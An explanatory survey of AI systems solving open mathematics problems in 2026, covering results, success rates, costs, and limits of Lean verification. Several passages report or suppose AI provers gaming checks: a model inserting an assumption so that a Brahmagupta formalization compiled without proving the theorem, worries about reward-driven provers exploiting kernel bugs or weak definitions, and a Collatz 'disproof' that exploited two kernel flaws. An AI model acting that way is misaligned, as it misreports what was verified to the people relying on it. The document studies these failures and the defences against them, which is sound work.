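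This method fails if even a few equations are wrong, because a bad equation early in a chain makes every value after it wrong. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, a collection of posts on Aaronson's blog, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz states the conjecture that, for large enough p, it is NP-hard to find an assignment that satisfies even 1% of the equations, even when some assignment satisfies 99% of them. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and almost all experts believe that no fast algorithm exists for any NP-hard problem.

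The Max Cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method from the 1990s always gets within about 12% of the best division. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, doing better in general is NP-hard. The conjecture implies similar limits for a large family of optimization problems, each with its own threshold.

A proof of this kind has to turn a problem known to be hard into a system of equations. It uses a code, a redundant way of writing down a value so that checking a few symbols is enough to detect cheating. Earlier attempts with two standard codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard code, did not succeed. The model invented another, which Moshkovitz describes as the Hadamard code "with a noise test". Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009 and needed weeks of study with colleagues, including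 Khot, to explain the new construction. OpenAI's paper also proves the hardness of Max Cut and similar problems without using Unique Games.

In the equation L = BPL, L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Such a program can keep a few counters and remember a few places in the input, but it can't copy the input. BPL is the class of problems that a program can solve with that much memory if it may also flip coins, as long as it rarely answers wrongly. For example, a program might explore a maze by turning at random, remembering only where it is and how many steps it has taken. The October proof shows that every problem in BPL has a program that solves it without coin flips in a similar amount of memory. Aaronson writes that this was never in serious doubt, but a whole community of researchers had been trying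 to prove it.

### October and November 2026

Late in October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many results in complexity theory rest. The hypothesis concerns 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether all the conditions in a list can be true at once when each offers three options. It states that the worst-case time needed to solve 3SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, reports that the new algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) time, which is still enormous but less than the hypothesis allows.

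In early November a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which dates from 2009 and began as a question about quantum computers. If a quantum algorithm answers yes or no after T queries about a hidden string of bits, the probability that it answers yes is a polynomial in those bits, of degree at most 2T. A bit has high influence if flipping it tends to change this probability a lot. The conjecture was that a polynomial of degree d that varies by a reasonable amount always has a bit whose influence is at least 1 divided by some fixed power of d. The new proof gives a lower bound of roughly 1/d⁶.

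An ordinary computer can use such a bit to imitate the quantum algorithm. It looks up the bit, substitutes its value into the polynomial and repeats with the next influential bit. When none remains, the polynomial is nearly constant, and its value gives the answer. The number of lookups is at most a fixed power of T. So for yes-or-no questions about random bits, quantum computers have no dramatic advantage on most inputs. Physical Superintelligence ran its own harness around an internal Claude model, and Aaronson did not know how much of the credit belonged to the harness and how much to the model.

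On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, having found it with internal Claude models. Six weeks earlier, the best result had ruled out zeros in only a quarter of the critical strip.

### How many problems, and at what cost?

Counts over a fixed list of problems are more informative than individual examples, because it is easy to pick impressive examples from 2026. On December 2, 2026, djbinder published a count that did not depend on an AI company's choice of problems. djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, then recorded which had been resolved and when. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Before 2026, the record for a single year was four.

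The ranking measures attention rather than difficulty or importance. Problems with well-known names are also easier to find in papers than those that specialists describe in several different ways. djbinder counts solutions by people who relied heavily on AI as well as those that AI produced alone. Still, these limitations seem unlikely to explain the jump in the count from at most four a year to 32 in six months.

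The October release is the best source on how often AI fails. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 major open problems, and OpenAI reported results on 372 of them, or 9%. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. That is around 234 full solutions, or about 6% of the problems attempted. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%.

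Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, which is evidence against the idea that AI mainly searches through odd cases until one breaks a conjecture. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade.

Leech and colleagues estimate that the three hours of ChatGPT Pro used per result cost between $100 and $1,000, and stress that this figure is rough. They also infer that OpenAI, which had previously used swarms of 10,000 agents, cannot have done so for a typical problem. The cost estimate excludes failed attempts. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, then at a 9% success rate each result costs about eleven times as much, or $1,100 to $11,000. Even $11,000 would pay for only a small part of a year of a mathematician's time.

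### Three divisions of labor

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a benchmark of open problems, counts a problem as "solved by AI" only if the core ideas unambiguously came from AI. It relies mainly on reports from the people involved, who sometimes can't tell where the ideas came from. For one problem, a coauthor wrote that "it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between human and AI reasoning, and another recalled that people had made some of the most important decisions. Epoch AI did not count that problem as solved by AI. The division between human and AI work is clearer in three other cases from 2026, and people did a different part of the work in each.

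Levent Alpöge took part in the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, so a computer had to check it.

A paper of November 23 by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved an open problem about minimum spanning trees. Given a list of possible links between towns and the cost of each, the task is to find the cheapest set of links that connects every town. Since the 1990s computer scientists have had a method whose expected running time is proportional to the number of links, but it relies on randomness. The paper gives an algorithm that does as well without randomness, which had been an open problem for decades. According to a post on Aaronson's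 blog that month, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three wrote that the main ideas of their algorithm were "entirely generated by AI". The model was GPT-6.2 Astra. The three verified the result, simplified it and made it clear to others.

James Freitag and Scott Mutchnik asked a model for a counterexample and, once they had one, wrote their own proofs that it worked. This division of work is natural for a counterexample because it is a definite object that mathematicians can study directly, regardless of how it was found.

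People chose the question in all three cases, as they did for the October results, which typically needed one prompt and no further help. But how much mathematical judgment people supplied after choosing it varied widely. Alpöge's involvement is closest to ordinary collaboration. For Khanna, Putterman and Song, the hard part was understanding an existing argument, which is closer to the work of a referee or a textbook author.

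### What the solved problems have in common

Specialists already agreed on the statement of every problem in this chronology. Moshkovitz can state the Unique Games Conjecture in one sentence, and its terms have had fixed meanings for decades. Agreement also makes a problem easier to formalize. The October theorem about the zeta function takes nine lines to state in Lean because Mathlib already defines the function. Leech and colleagues conclude that this leaves little room to rig the statement.

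Most of the problems also had a large literature, which the models used well. Roman Sauer, a mathematician who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), favors a technique that replaces a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert later extended the work. Both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, in Sauer's view, "could not be farther apart". The zeta-function paper likewise describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, though it also introduces a new sieve, a tool for picking out primes. People had proved many special cases of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture before AI proved it in full.

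A large literature helps because a model is trained on far more of it than any one mathematician has read. Someone who knows Sauer's technique is unlikely to be an expert on both of the problems it helped to solve. But models do more than recombine existing work. Moshkovitz, who knew the previous attempts well, found the code in the Unique Games proof "completely new" and bizarre.

The solved problems also had a clear test of success. Mathematicians can check whether a proposed map refutes the Jacobian conjecture. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be too long for anyone to read, but a proof assistant's kernel can accept or reject it. A model can therefore try many approaches without an expert judging each one.

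These features may reflect how people choose problems as much as what AI can do. Companies that want to demonstrate progress pick famous problems with clear answers, and benchmark designers need tasks that a program can grade, so the record contains few attempts at vaguer questions. Success has gone together with agreed statements, a rich literature and a clear test, but this doesn't establish that AI needs all three.

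### What the failures show

An agreed statement and a clear test do not guarantee that AI can solve a problem. The October model failed on about nine in ten problems, although people had already stated all of them. Adamczewski and Bloom measured the success rate systematically in *FrontierMath Erdős* and found it was even lower. Thomas Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, favoring the interesting and difficult ones. Five AI models each had $300 to spend per problem, and only a complete proof or disproof in Lean counted. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%.

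The two success rates are not directly comparable. OpenAI's October results came from a different model, which could answer in prose, and they included special cases. Bloom had also picked hard problems from a list that people and AI systems had been working through for almost a year, so many of the easier ones had already been solved. But both rates suggest that a single affordable attempt at a hard open problem picked in advance usually failed in the autumn of 2026.

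Some problems that were still unsolved in October were solved soon afterward. Aaronson was surprised that the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was missing from the release and assumed that OpenAI had tried it. A month later, another company announced a proof, using a different model and its own harness. The Riemann hypothesis went from a partial result to a full proof in about a month. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a problem is beyond AI, especially if the attempt used only a few hours of computation.

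## What does a computer-checked proof leave unchecked?

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the reader knows that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and any assumptions written into the statement. But the formal statement may not mean what people think it means, or it may include an extra assumption that assumes most of what was to be proved. The checker may also have a bug, and the proof may be correct without anyone understanding it.

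### A valid proof about the wrong definition

PAC learnability requires a single sample size that works for every distribution. Suppose that someone writing the definition in Lean puts the sample size, m₀, after the distribution D instead of before it:

$$\exists A\;\forall \varepsilon,\delta\;\forall D\;\exists m_0\;\forall f\;\forall m \ge m_0:\quad \Pr\big[L(A(S)) \le \varepsilon\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

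The sample size may now depend on the distribution, which changes what counts as learnable. For example, the class of all rules that label each natural number 0 or 1 can label any finite set of numbers in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite and it isn't PAC learnable. Under the altered definition, however, a learner can succeed by repeating the label of any number it has seen and answering 0 for every other number.

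The proof is short. Given D, ε and δ, there is an N such that the numbers from N upward have a total probability of at most ε, because the probabilities of the natural numbers add up to 1. Let p be the smallest probability among the numbers below N that have positive probability. By the same reasoning as for thresholds, the chance that m examples miss at least one of these numbers is at most Ne^(−pm), which is no more than δ once m reaches ln(N/δ)/p. With that many examples, the learner has memorized every number below N that can occur, with probability at least 1 − δ. It can then be wrong only on numbers from N upward, so its error is at most ε, whatever the true rule is.

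However, N and p depend on D. If D spreads its probability evenly over a thousand numbers, the learner needs about 3,000 examples to guarantee an error of about 5% for every possible rule. For a million numbers, it needs about three million examples. No single sample size is enough for all distributions, whereas 74 examples were enough for thresholds.

Lean's kernel would accept this proof because every step is right. The slip is easy to overlook because the altered definition resembles a weaker property that learning theorists call consistency. Half of the main theorem about VC dimension would still hold, since classes with finite VC dimension are learnable under both definitions, so someone who needed only that half might not notice the error. The other half, that every learnable class has finite VC dimension, becomes false.

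*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a similar example from analysis. A continuous function f on a nonempty compact set attains its maximum, meaning that there is a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. Swapping the quantifiers gives the claim that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivial because x can be y. In the paper's pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of the formalizations by a leading AI translator changed the meaning.

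Other mistakes make a statement false. Xena shows a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows the numbers to be zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. No valid proof of this version exists, so a long failed search gives people a reason to reread it, but they get no such warning when a mistake makes a statement too easy.

### An assumption that does the work

Brahmagupta's formula gives the area of a four-sided figure whose corners lie on a circle. If the sides are a, b, c and d, and s is half their sum, the area is

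$$\sqrt{(s-a)(s-b)(s-c)(s-d)}.$$

Brahmagupta's formula gives the area of a quadrilateral inscribed in a circle as √((s − a)(s − b)(s − c)(s − d)), where a, b, c and d are the side lengths and s is half their sum. For a rectangle with sides 3 and 4, s is 7 and the area is √144, or 12. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, working with a Lean harness, formalized this theorem by introducing the area as a number K and assuming an equation for K that already split the figure into triangles. The model also replaced the circle with a condition on angles. The proof compiled, but it proved an identity about K, and nothing in the formal statement connected K to the area of an actual figure.

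In an extreme case, the assumptions contradict one another, so any conclusion follows from them. This is a real danger in a field that works by proposing conditions on agents. A theorem about every agent that meets five conditions is vacuous if no agent can meet all five, but the kernel would still accept its proof.

An assumption can also enter a proof as an axiom. Anyone can declare a new axiom in a Lean file, and a theorem that relies on it looks the same as one that doesn't.

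### How the October release fared

Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

A month later, according to the Xena post, people had still not checked the Lean code systematically, though the post gives no reason to expect the checks to fail. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with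 Lean code could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the main result.

### Bugs in the checker

A bug in the kernel can be worse than a bad definition, because a single accepted contradiction is enough to prove anything. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it, but it was invalid because the kernel failed to check one part of a complicated kind of type definition (de Moura 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Three days after the disproof was published, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

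A week-old version of NanoDa, an independent kernel, had also accepted the disproof. NanoDa checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both flaws. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen a public report of NanoDa's bug.

Lawrence Paulson (2026), a longtime developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Lean's kernel does too much and that storing whole proofs for others to recheck has not been worthwhile. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, partly answers this by reporting that an OpenAI cybersecurity system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that NanoDa caught all of them. This supports using a second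 kernel, although the evidence comes from a deliberate search for bugs and not from a false theorem that people had believed.

Some researchers worry that a prover might exploit such bugs without anyone asking it to. In May de Moura warned that reinforcement learning agents "will exploit every shortcut". A proof of a contradiction would be the best shortcut, because any statement can be proved from it. If a prover found one during training, the reward would make it more likely to use it again. Developers would notice if the prover solved everything at once, but they would have more trouble noticing if it used the contradiction only on its hardest problems.

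As far as anyone knows, this has not happened. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls the concern theoretical and reports seeing no agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless told to. The kernel bugs in de Moura's postmortem were also hard to reach from ordinary Lean code, because using them requires writing a program that builds a malformed definition and sends it straight to the kernel. Someone who read that code would probably find it odd, but it may be hard to locate in a proof of millions of lines.

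A prover that writes its own statements can cheat more easily, by choosing a weak definition or adding a convenient assumption, and the kernel will still accept the proof. It may do this without intending to deceive, because the easier version is the one it managed to prove. In a field whose definitions are still changing, this seems more pressing than kernel bugs.

### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

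Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a good test of these safeguards, since nobody could read its 17 million lines of Lean. People took about a day to satisfy themselves that it was correct. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof on November 21.

The statement comes from Mathlib. It excludes the trivial zeros (−2, −4, −6 and so on) and the number 1, where the zeta function has no value. A function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary value there. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described the formal statement long before the proof appeared, so nobody could have tailored it to the proof. Members of the community put the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem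 has exactly this statement.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the three axioms that the proof depends on, all standard in Lean. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another is a version of the axiom of choice, which allows one to pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third allows mathematicians to treat equivalent objects as a single object, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction.

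Several kernels then checked the proof itself. Lean's own kernel replayed all 175,187 files without rejecting any. NanoDa accepted the full proof in 28 minutes on a large machine, and a newer checker, con-leche, did so in just over three minutes. Older copies of con-leche and its sister program con-ron gave no verdict because they did not support one of the definitions in the proof. By the next day, the Lean community reported that both programs had accepted it.

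Con-leche deserves particular trust because it comes with a proof that, if set theory is consistent, its algorithm can never accept a contradiction. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under heavy supervision by Breitner. The proof also helps with the more basic worry that Lean's logic might be flawed even if every program implements it correctly. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) offers similar reassurance, citing a 1997 paper that shows how to translate between set theory and a close relative of Lean's logic. Translating that logic into set theory requires extra axioms about very large sets.

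Con-leche could still give a wrong answer if the compiler that built it had a bug. Con-ron is proved to follow the same algorithm but is written in another programming language, so the same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both.

The checkers worked from an exported file that contains the proof as plain data and can't run code. This protects them from a malicious proof that attacks the software around the kernel. That software has bugs too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a fault in how Lean split strings of text, which led Lean to display a tiny, nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version that Sutherland used to compile Alpöge's proof.

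### Proofs that people don't yet understand

The Unique Games Conjecture already had a Lean certificate when Dana Moshkovitz tried to read OpenAI's proof of it on the evening of the company's October release. She found much of the proof unclear, with a lot of earlier work mentioned by name but too little discussion of it. "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics," she wrote to her husband, Aaronson, who published some of her messages. It appeared to Aaronson that people understood almost none of the new proofs.

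In early November, after weeks of study with colleagues and help from GPT-6 Astra, Moshkovitz gave a three-hour public lecture on the proof. According to Aaronson, she explained where earlier attempts had got stuck and how the new code avoids their problems, but did not reach the analysis showing that the code catches cheating. She also identified ideas that may be useful elsewhere, such as a quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one. The certificate had established the theorem a month earlier, but it did not include these explanations or point out which ideas might be reused.

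Understanding a proof doesn't always take so long. By the time Physical Superintelligence announced its proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, experts had read and understood it, and four computer scientists had written an exposition. The gap between verifying a proof and understanding it also predates AI. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged others to formalize one of his theorems because he had "some small lingering doubts" about it. According to de Moura, Johan Commelin's team verified the proof, and even simplified it, without fully understanding it.

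A readable paper that accompanies a Lean proof can also mislead, because its argument may not be the one that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version of it. The faulty proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. The model instead used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. The theorem is true, but a reader who took the Lean code as support for the written proof would have accepted the wrong factorization.

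The same paper finds mismatches between the written and Lean proofs in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. One lemma in the written version controls a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other paper because Lean has not checked it, though they do not claim that it is wrong. The mismatches matter most to people who want to reuse a lemma or a method, since the final theorem holds whether or not the written proof is correct.

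### Practices that catch these errors

The simplest way to avoid a wrong statement is to keep the statement short and build it from library definitions that many people have already examined, but this isn't always possible. At the time of Xena's post, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Axiom's classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's agents proved it, because if they had defined one of these groups wrongly, the real group would probably have been missing from the list and the theorem would have been false.

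A new definition needs test lemmas, small theorems that should hold if the definition is right. For PAC learnability, one could prove that thresholds on a line are learnable and that the class of all yes-or-no rules on the natural numbers is not. The altered definition passes the first test but fails the second, so it is important to include examples that the definition should exclude. For a theorem with many assumptions, a useful test is to construct something that satisfies them all.

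*SHADOWBENCH* automates a version of this idea. It checks whether a submitted theorem implies or follows from related statements, called shadows. The faulty version of Brahmagupta's formula failed in both directions. Another check is to remove or weaken a condition and see what changes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* does this for the formal statements in Alpöge's release, which covers the Riemann hypothesis and also similar functions. In two of the statements about those functions, replacing a strict inequality with a weaker one would include genuine zeros off the critical line.

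Ganesh's system has the model compare the two statements clause by clause. For each object, assumption and quantifier in the original, the model must find the matching part of the Lean code. It then looks for anything in the code that is not in the original, which is how one would find a hypothesis like the equation for K. No such procedure can be perfect. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. But their result concerns the worst case, and a specialist can usually judge a nine-line statement.

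An axiom audit takes a single command, `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on. It exposes a leftover `sorry` or an invented axiom, but it can't detect an assumption inside the statement or a misleading definition. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* illustrates the difference with six small flawed files, most of which seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. The audit and strict rules about axioms caught two, and rechecking with the kernel caught another. The other three had changed the meaning of the terms and passed every automatic check, including one by a second kernel, so only a person reading the definitions could catch them.

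Checking a proof with more than one kernel has become much easier since the Collatz episode. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and the command `lake check --paranoid` runs all of them on an exported proof. The kernels need to be up to date, as NanoDa's week-old bug showed. Project size is also becoming a problem. De Moura mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and warns that the current way of running outside kernels will not work at that scale.

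## Has AI solved open problems in learning theory?

In November 2026 an AI system proved a weaker form of the sample compression conjecture, which had been a central open problem in learning theory for three decades. The full conjecture is still open. In the fifteen months before the proof, models had answered several smaller questions in learning theory and related areas of statistics and optimization.

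### GPT-5 on optimization and networks

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) collects case studies from several sciences, including a test on a result that people had already proved. Gradient descent minimizes a function f by repeatedly stepping downhill, with each step η times the gradient. If f is convex and its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, the method converges for any η below 2/L. Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani asked in 2025 for which η the successive values of f also form a convex curve, so that no step lowers f by more than the step before it. The first version of their paper proved that η ≤ 1/L is enough and that the property can fail above 1.75/L. The second version settled the remaining range by proving that η ≤ 1.75/L is enough.

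In August 2025 Sébastien Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked for a better condition. After about 17 minutes the model returned a proof for η ≤ 1.5/L. If D_k is the decrease in f at step k, and Δ_k is the change in the gradient during that step, then

$$D_k - D_{k+1} \ge \Big(\frac{3}{2L} - \eta\Big)\,\lVert \Delta_k \rVert^2,$$

which is never negative when η is at most 1.5/L. Bubeck checked the proof by hand and read the model's reasoning to make sure that it had not searched the web. Bubeck estimated that some experts could have found this improvement in hours and most in a few days. OpenAI's internal models, which could think for a few hours, later derived the optimal 1.75/L from the question alone.

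Another case study concerned an open problem that Jan Ramon and Constantin Comendant posed at the 2012 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT). A network grows one node at a time, and each new node links to one existing node. Every node has a hidden attractiveness, either 1 or w. The chance that a new node links to a given node is proportional to the total attractiveness of that node's neighbors. The question is whether someone who sees only the finished network can work out w.

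GPT-5 proposed counting the leaves, the nodes with a single link. Suppose that the two values are equally likely. In a large network of t nodes, about half of the newcomers then link to a node of attractiveness 1, and the chances of all the nodes are proportional to numbers that add up to about (w + 1)t. Let x be the number of leaves attached to nodes of attractiveness 1, divided by t. A newcomer becomes such a leaf with probability 1/2. It links to an existing one, which then stops being a leaf, with probability x/(w + 1). The fraction x settles where the average gain per newcomer equals x itself, so x = (w + 1)/(2(w + 2)). The same reasoning for leaves attached to nodes of attractiveness w gives (w + 1)/(2(2w + 1)), and the two add up to

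$$f(w) = \frac{3(w+1)^2}{2(w+2)(2w+1)}.$$

This fraction rises from 2/3 at w = 1 towards 3/4 as w grows, so the share of leaves determines w. (Values below 1 give no new cases, because swapping the two kinds of node turns w into 1/w.) If 67.5% of the nodes in a very large network are leaves, w is 2. The curve is flat near w = 1, so telling w = 1 from w = 2 requires detecting a difference of less than one percentage point.

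Ramon and Comendant had also asked for a guarantee that the network need not be impractically large for a given accuracy, and they had let the two values have unequal probabilities. The question given to GPT-5 left out both. Bubeck and colleagues believe a more careful version of the argument would provide the guarantee, but they did not work it out.

GPT-5, running in a harness, found the whole outline without help but skipped some details. When asked to fill them in, GPT-5 without the harness cited a theorem as proving that a quantity tends to zero, although the theorem proves only that the quantity has a limit. After some pushback, it found a correct but complicated argument, which people replaced with a simpler one. They also compared the formula with simulated networks of 100,000 nodes. This was the first COLT open problem they had tried, so they had not selected it from many failed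 attempts, though they had preferred a topic they knew.

### Does more data always help?

A learning curve shows how a method's average performance changes with the amount of data. People have built simple examples in which, contrary to expectation, more data makes the fitted model worse on average. In those examples the data come from a distribution that the model can't represent. The review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) asked what happens when the data do come from one of the model's distributions and the model is fitted by maximum likelihood, the standard method, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable.

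Even the simplest case was unsettled. Take n numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown variance. The maximum likelihood estimate of the variance is the average of their squares. To measure the error, one can use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here says how much worse the fitted distribution predicts new data than the true one. For n > 2 its average is

$$E_n = \frac12\left[\frac{n}{n-2} - 1 + \psi\!\left(\frac n2\right) - \log\frac n2\right],$$

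where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The average is about 0.82 for three numbers, 0.36 for four and 0.07 for ten. With one or two numbers it is infinite, because the estimated variance is too often close to zero.

To prove that E_n always falls as n grows, we have to show that the fall in n/(n − 2) outweighs the rise in ψ(n/2) − log(n/2) towards zero. The derivative of ψ at t is less than 1/t + 1/t², so if we treat n as a continuous variable, the derivative of the bracket is less than 2/n² − 2/(n − 2)², which is negative. More data therefore always helps in this case.

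Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, report that versions of GPT-5.2 Pro proved this and more. The result holds for normal distributions in any number of dimensions, whether or not the mean is known, and for gamma distributions with an unknown scale. In all these cases, each new data point also helps less than the one before. When the true and fitted distributions are swapped in the KL divergence, more data helps for the exponential families, a much larger group of models, though this part uses a known argument. The theorems do not cover every correctly specified model, so they only partly answer the review's question.

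Sellke and Yin, both researchers at OpenAI, supplied no proof ideas. An unreleased model solved the original problem first, and the public GPT-5.2 Pro then solved it on its first attempt without seeing that proof. It reproduced the other core results after three short follow-up prompts, such as "what about reverse KL? do things work there?" Sellke and Yin checked the proofs, rearranged the text and wrote the introduction. They found one mathematical mistake, a reversed inequality that did not affect anything later.

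### Learning with more than two labels

The VC dimension indicates how many examples a learner needs when there are two possible labels. With more labels, the corresponding quantity is the DS dimension, which Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz introduced in 2014. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a finite, nonempty set of labelings such that, for each labeling in the set and each input, another labeling in the set differs from it only at that input. With two labels, such a set must contain every possible labeling, so the definition reduces to the VC dimension.

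Researchers showed in 2022 that a class with any number of labels is learnable exactly when its DS dimension d is finite. But their upper bound on the number of examples grew like d^1.5, while the best lower bound grew like d. For d = 100, the two bounds differ by a factor of ten, ignoring constants and logarithms. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (Pabbaraju, 2026) closed this gap. When some rule in the class gets every label right, the number of examples needed is (d + log(1/δ))/ε up to a constant factor, the same formula as for two labels.

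The key step is a conjecture that Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz made in 2014. Fix n inputs and let W be the set of labelings that the class gives them. If we write labels as numbers, each labeling is a list (w₁, …, w_n). For each input i, group together the labelings that agree everywhere except possibly at i, and let N_i be the number of groups. Large groups are bad for a learner, because someone who knows every label but the i-th still has several candidates for it. The density of W measures this difficulty:

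$$\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(|W| - N_i\big).$$

The conjecture was that the density is at most a constant times d. An earlier theorem converts any bound on the density into a bound on the number of examples.

The proof is short when there are finitely many labels. Hanneke and colleagues had recently shown that every real-valued function on W is a linear combination of products such as w₁²w₄, each involving at most d of the coordinates. One can therefore choose |W| of these products that are linearly independent. A product that doesn't involve w_i is constant on each group for input i, so at most N_i of the chosen products leave out w_i, and at least |W| − N_i involve it. Summing |W| − N_i over all inputs counts each product at most d times, so the sum is at most d|W| and the density is at most d.

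In the paper's acknowledgment, Pabbaraju thanks ChatGPT for serving as a sounding board and for significant help with technical details in one part of the paper. That part covers learners that may return a short list of labels when no rule in the class has to be perfect. Pabbaraju does not credit ChatGPT there with proving the conjecture. The result is evidence that learning theorists use AI in their work, but not that AI can solve such a problem itself.

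### The sample compression conjecture

Sample compression is the problem of how much of a labeled sample one has to keep in order to recover all its labels. Suppose points in the plane are labeled 1 inside an unknown upright rectangle and 0 outside it. Given a million labeled points, one needs to keep only four: the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest of those labeled 1. The smallest upright rectangle around these four contains every point labeled 1. It also lies inside the true rectangle, so it contains no point labeled 0.

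In general, a compressor receives a sample that some rule in the class fits perfectly. It passes on at most k of the examples and perhaps a few extra bits. A reconstructor must use only these to produce a rule that correctly labels every example in the sample, including those it never received. The number k may depend on the class but not on the sample size.

Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced the idea in 1986 and proved that a class with such a scheme is PAC learnable. If k examples determine the rule, a sample of m examples can lead to at most about m^k different rules, ignoring the extra bits. If a given rule has error above ε, the probability that it fits all the examples not used to choose it is at most (1 − ε)^(m−k). For large m, the product of these two numbers is tiny, so the scheme is unlikely to produce a rule with error above ε.

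They also asked the reverse question, whether every learnable class has a compression scheme whose size depends only on its VC dimension d. In 1995 Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that a constant times d examples are enough. Early schemes needed about d log m examples for a sample of size m. In 2016 Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff found the first scheme for all classes whose size doesn't grow with the sample, but its size is exponential in d. The weaker conjecture, that some fixed power of d is enough, remained open for another decade.

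*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves the weaker conjecture with a scheme that keeps on the order of d² log² d examples and d log² d extra bits. When d doubles, the exponential bound is roughly squared, while the new one grows by a little more than a factor of four. The theorem bounds the size of the compressed sample but not the time needed to find it.

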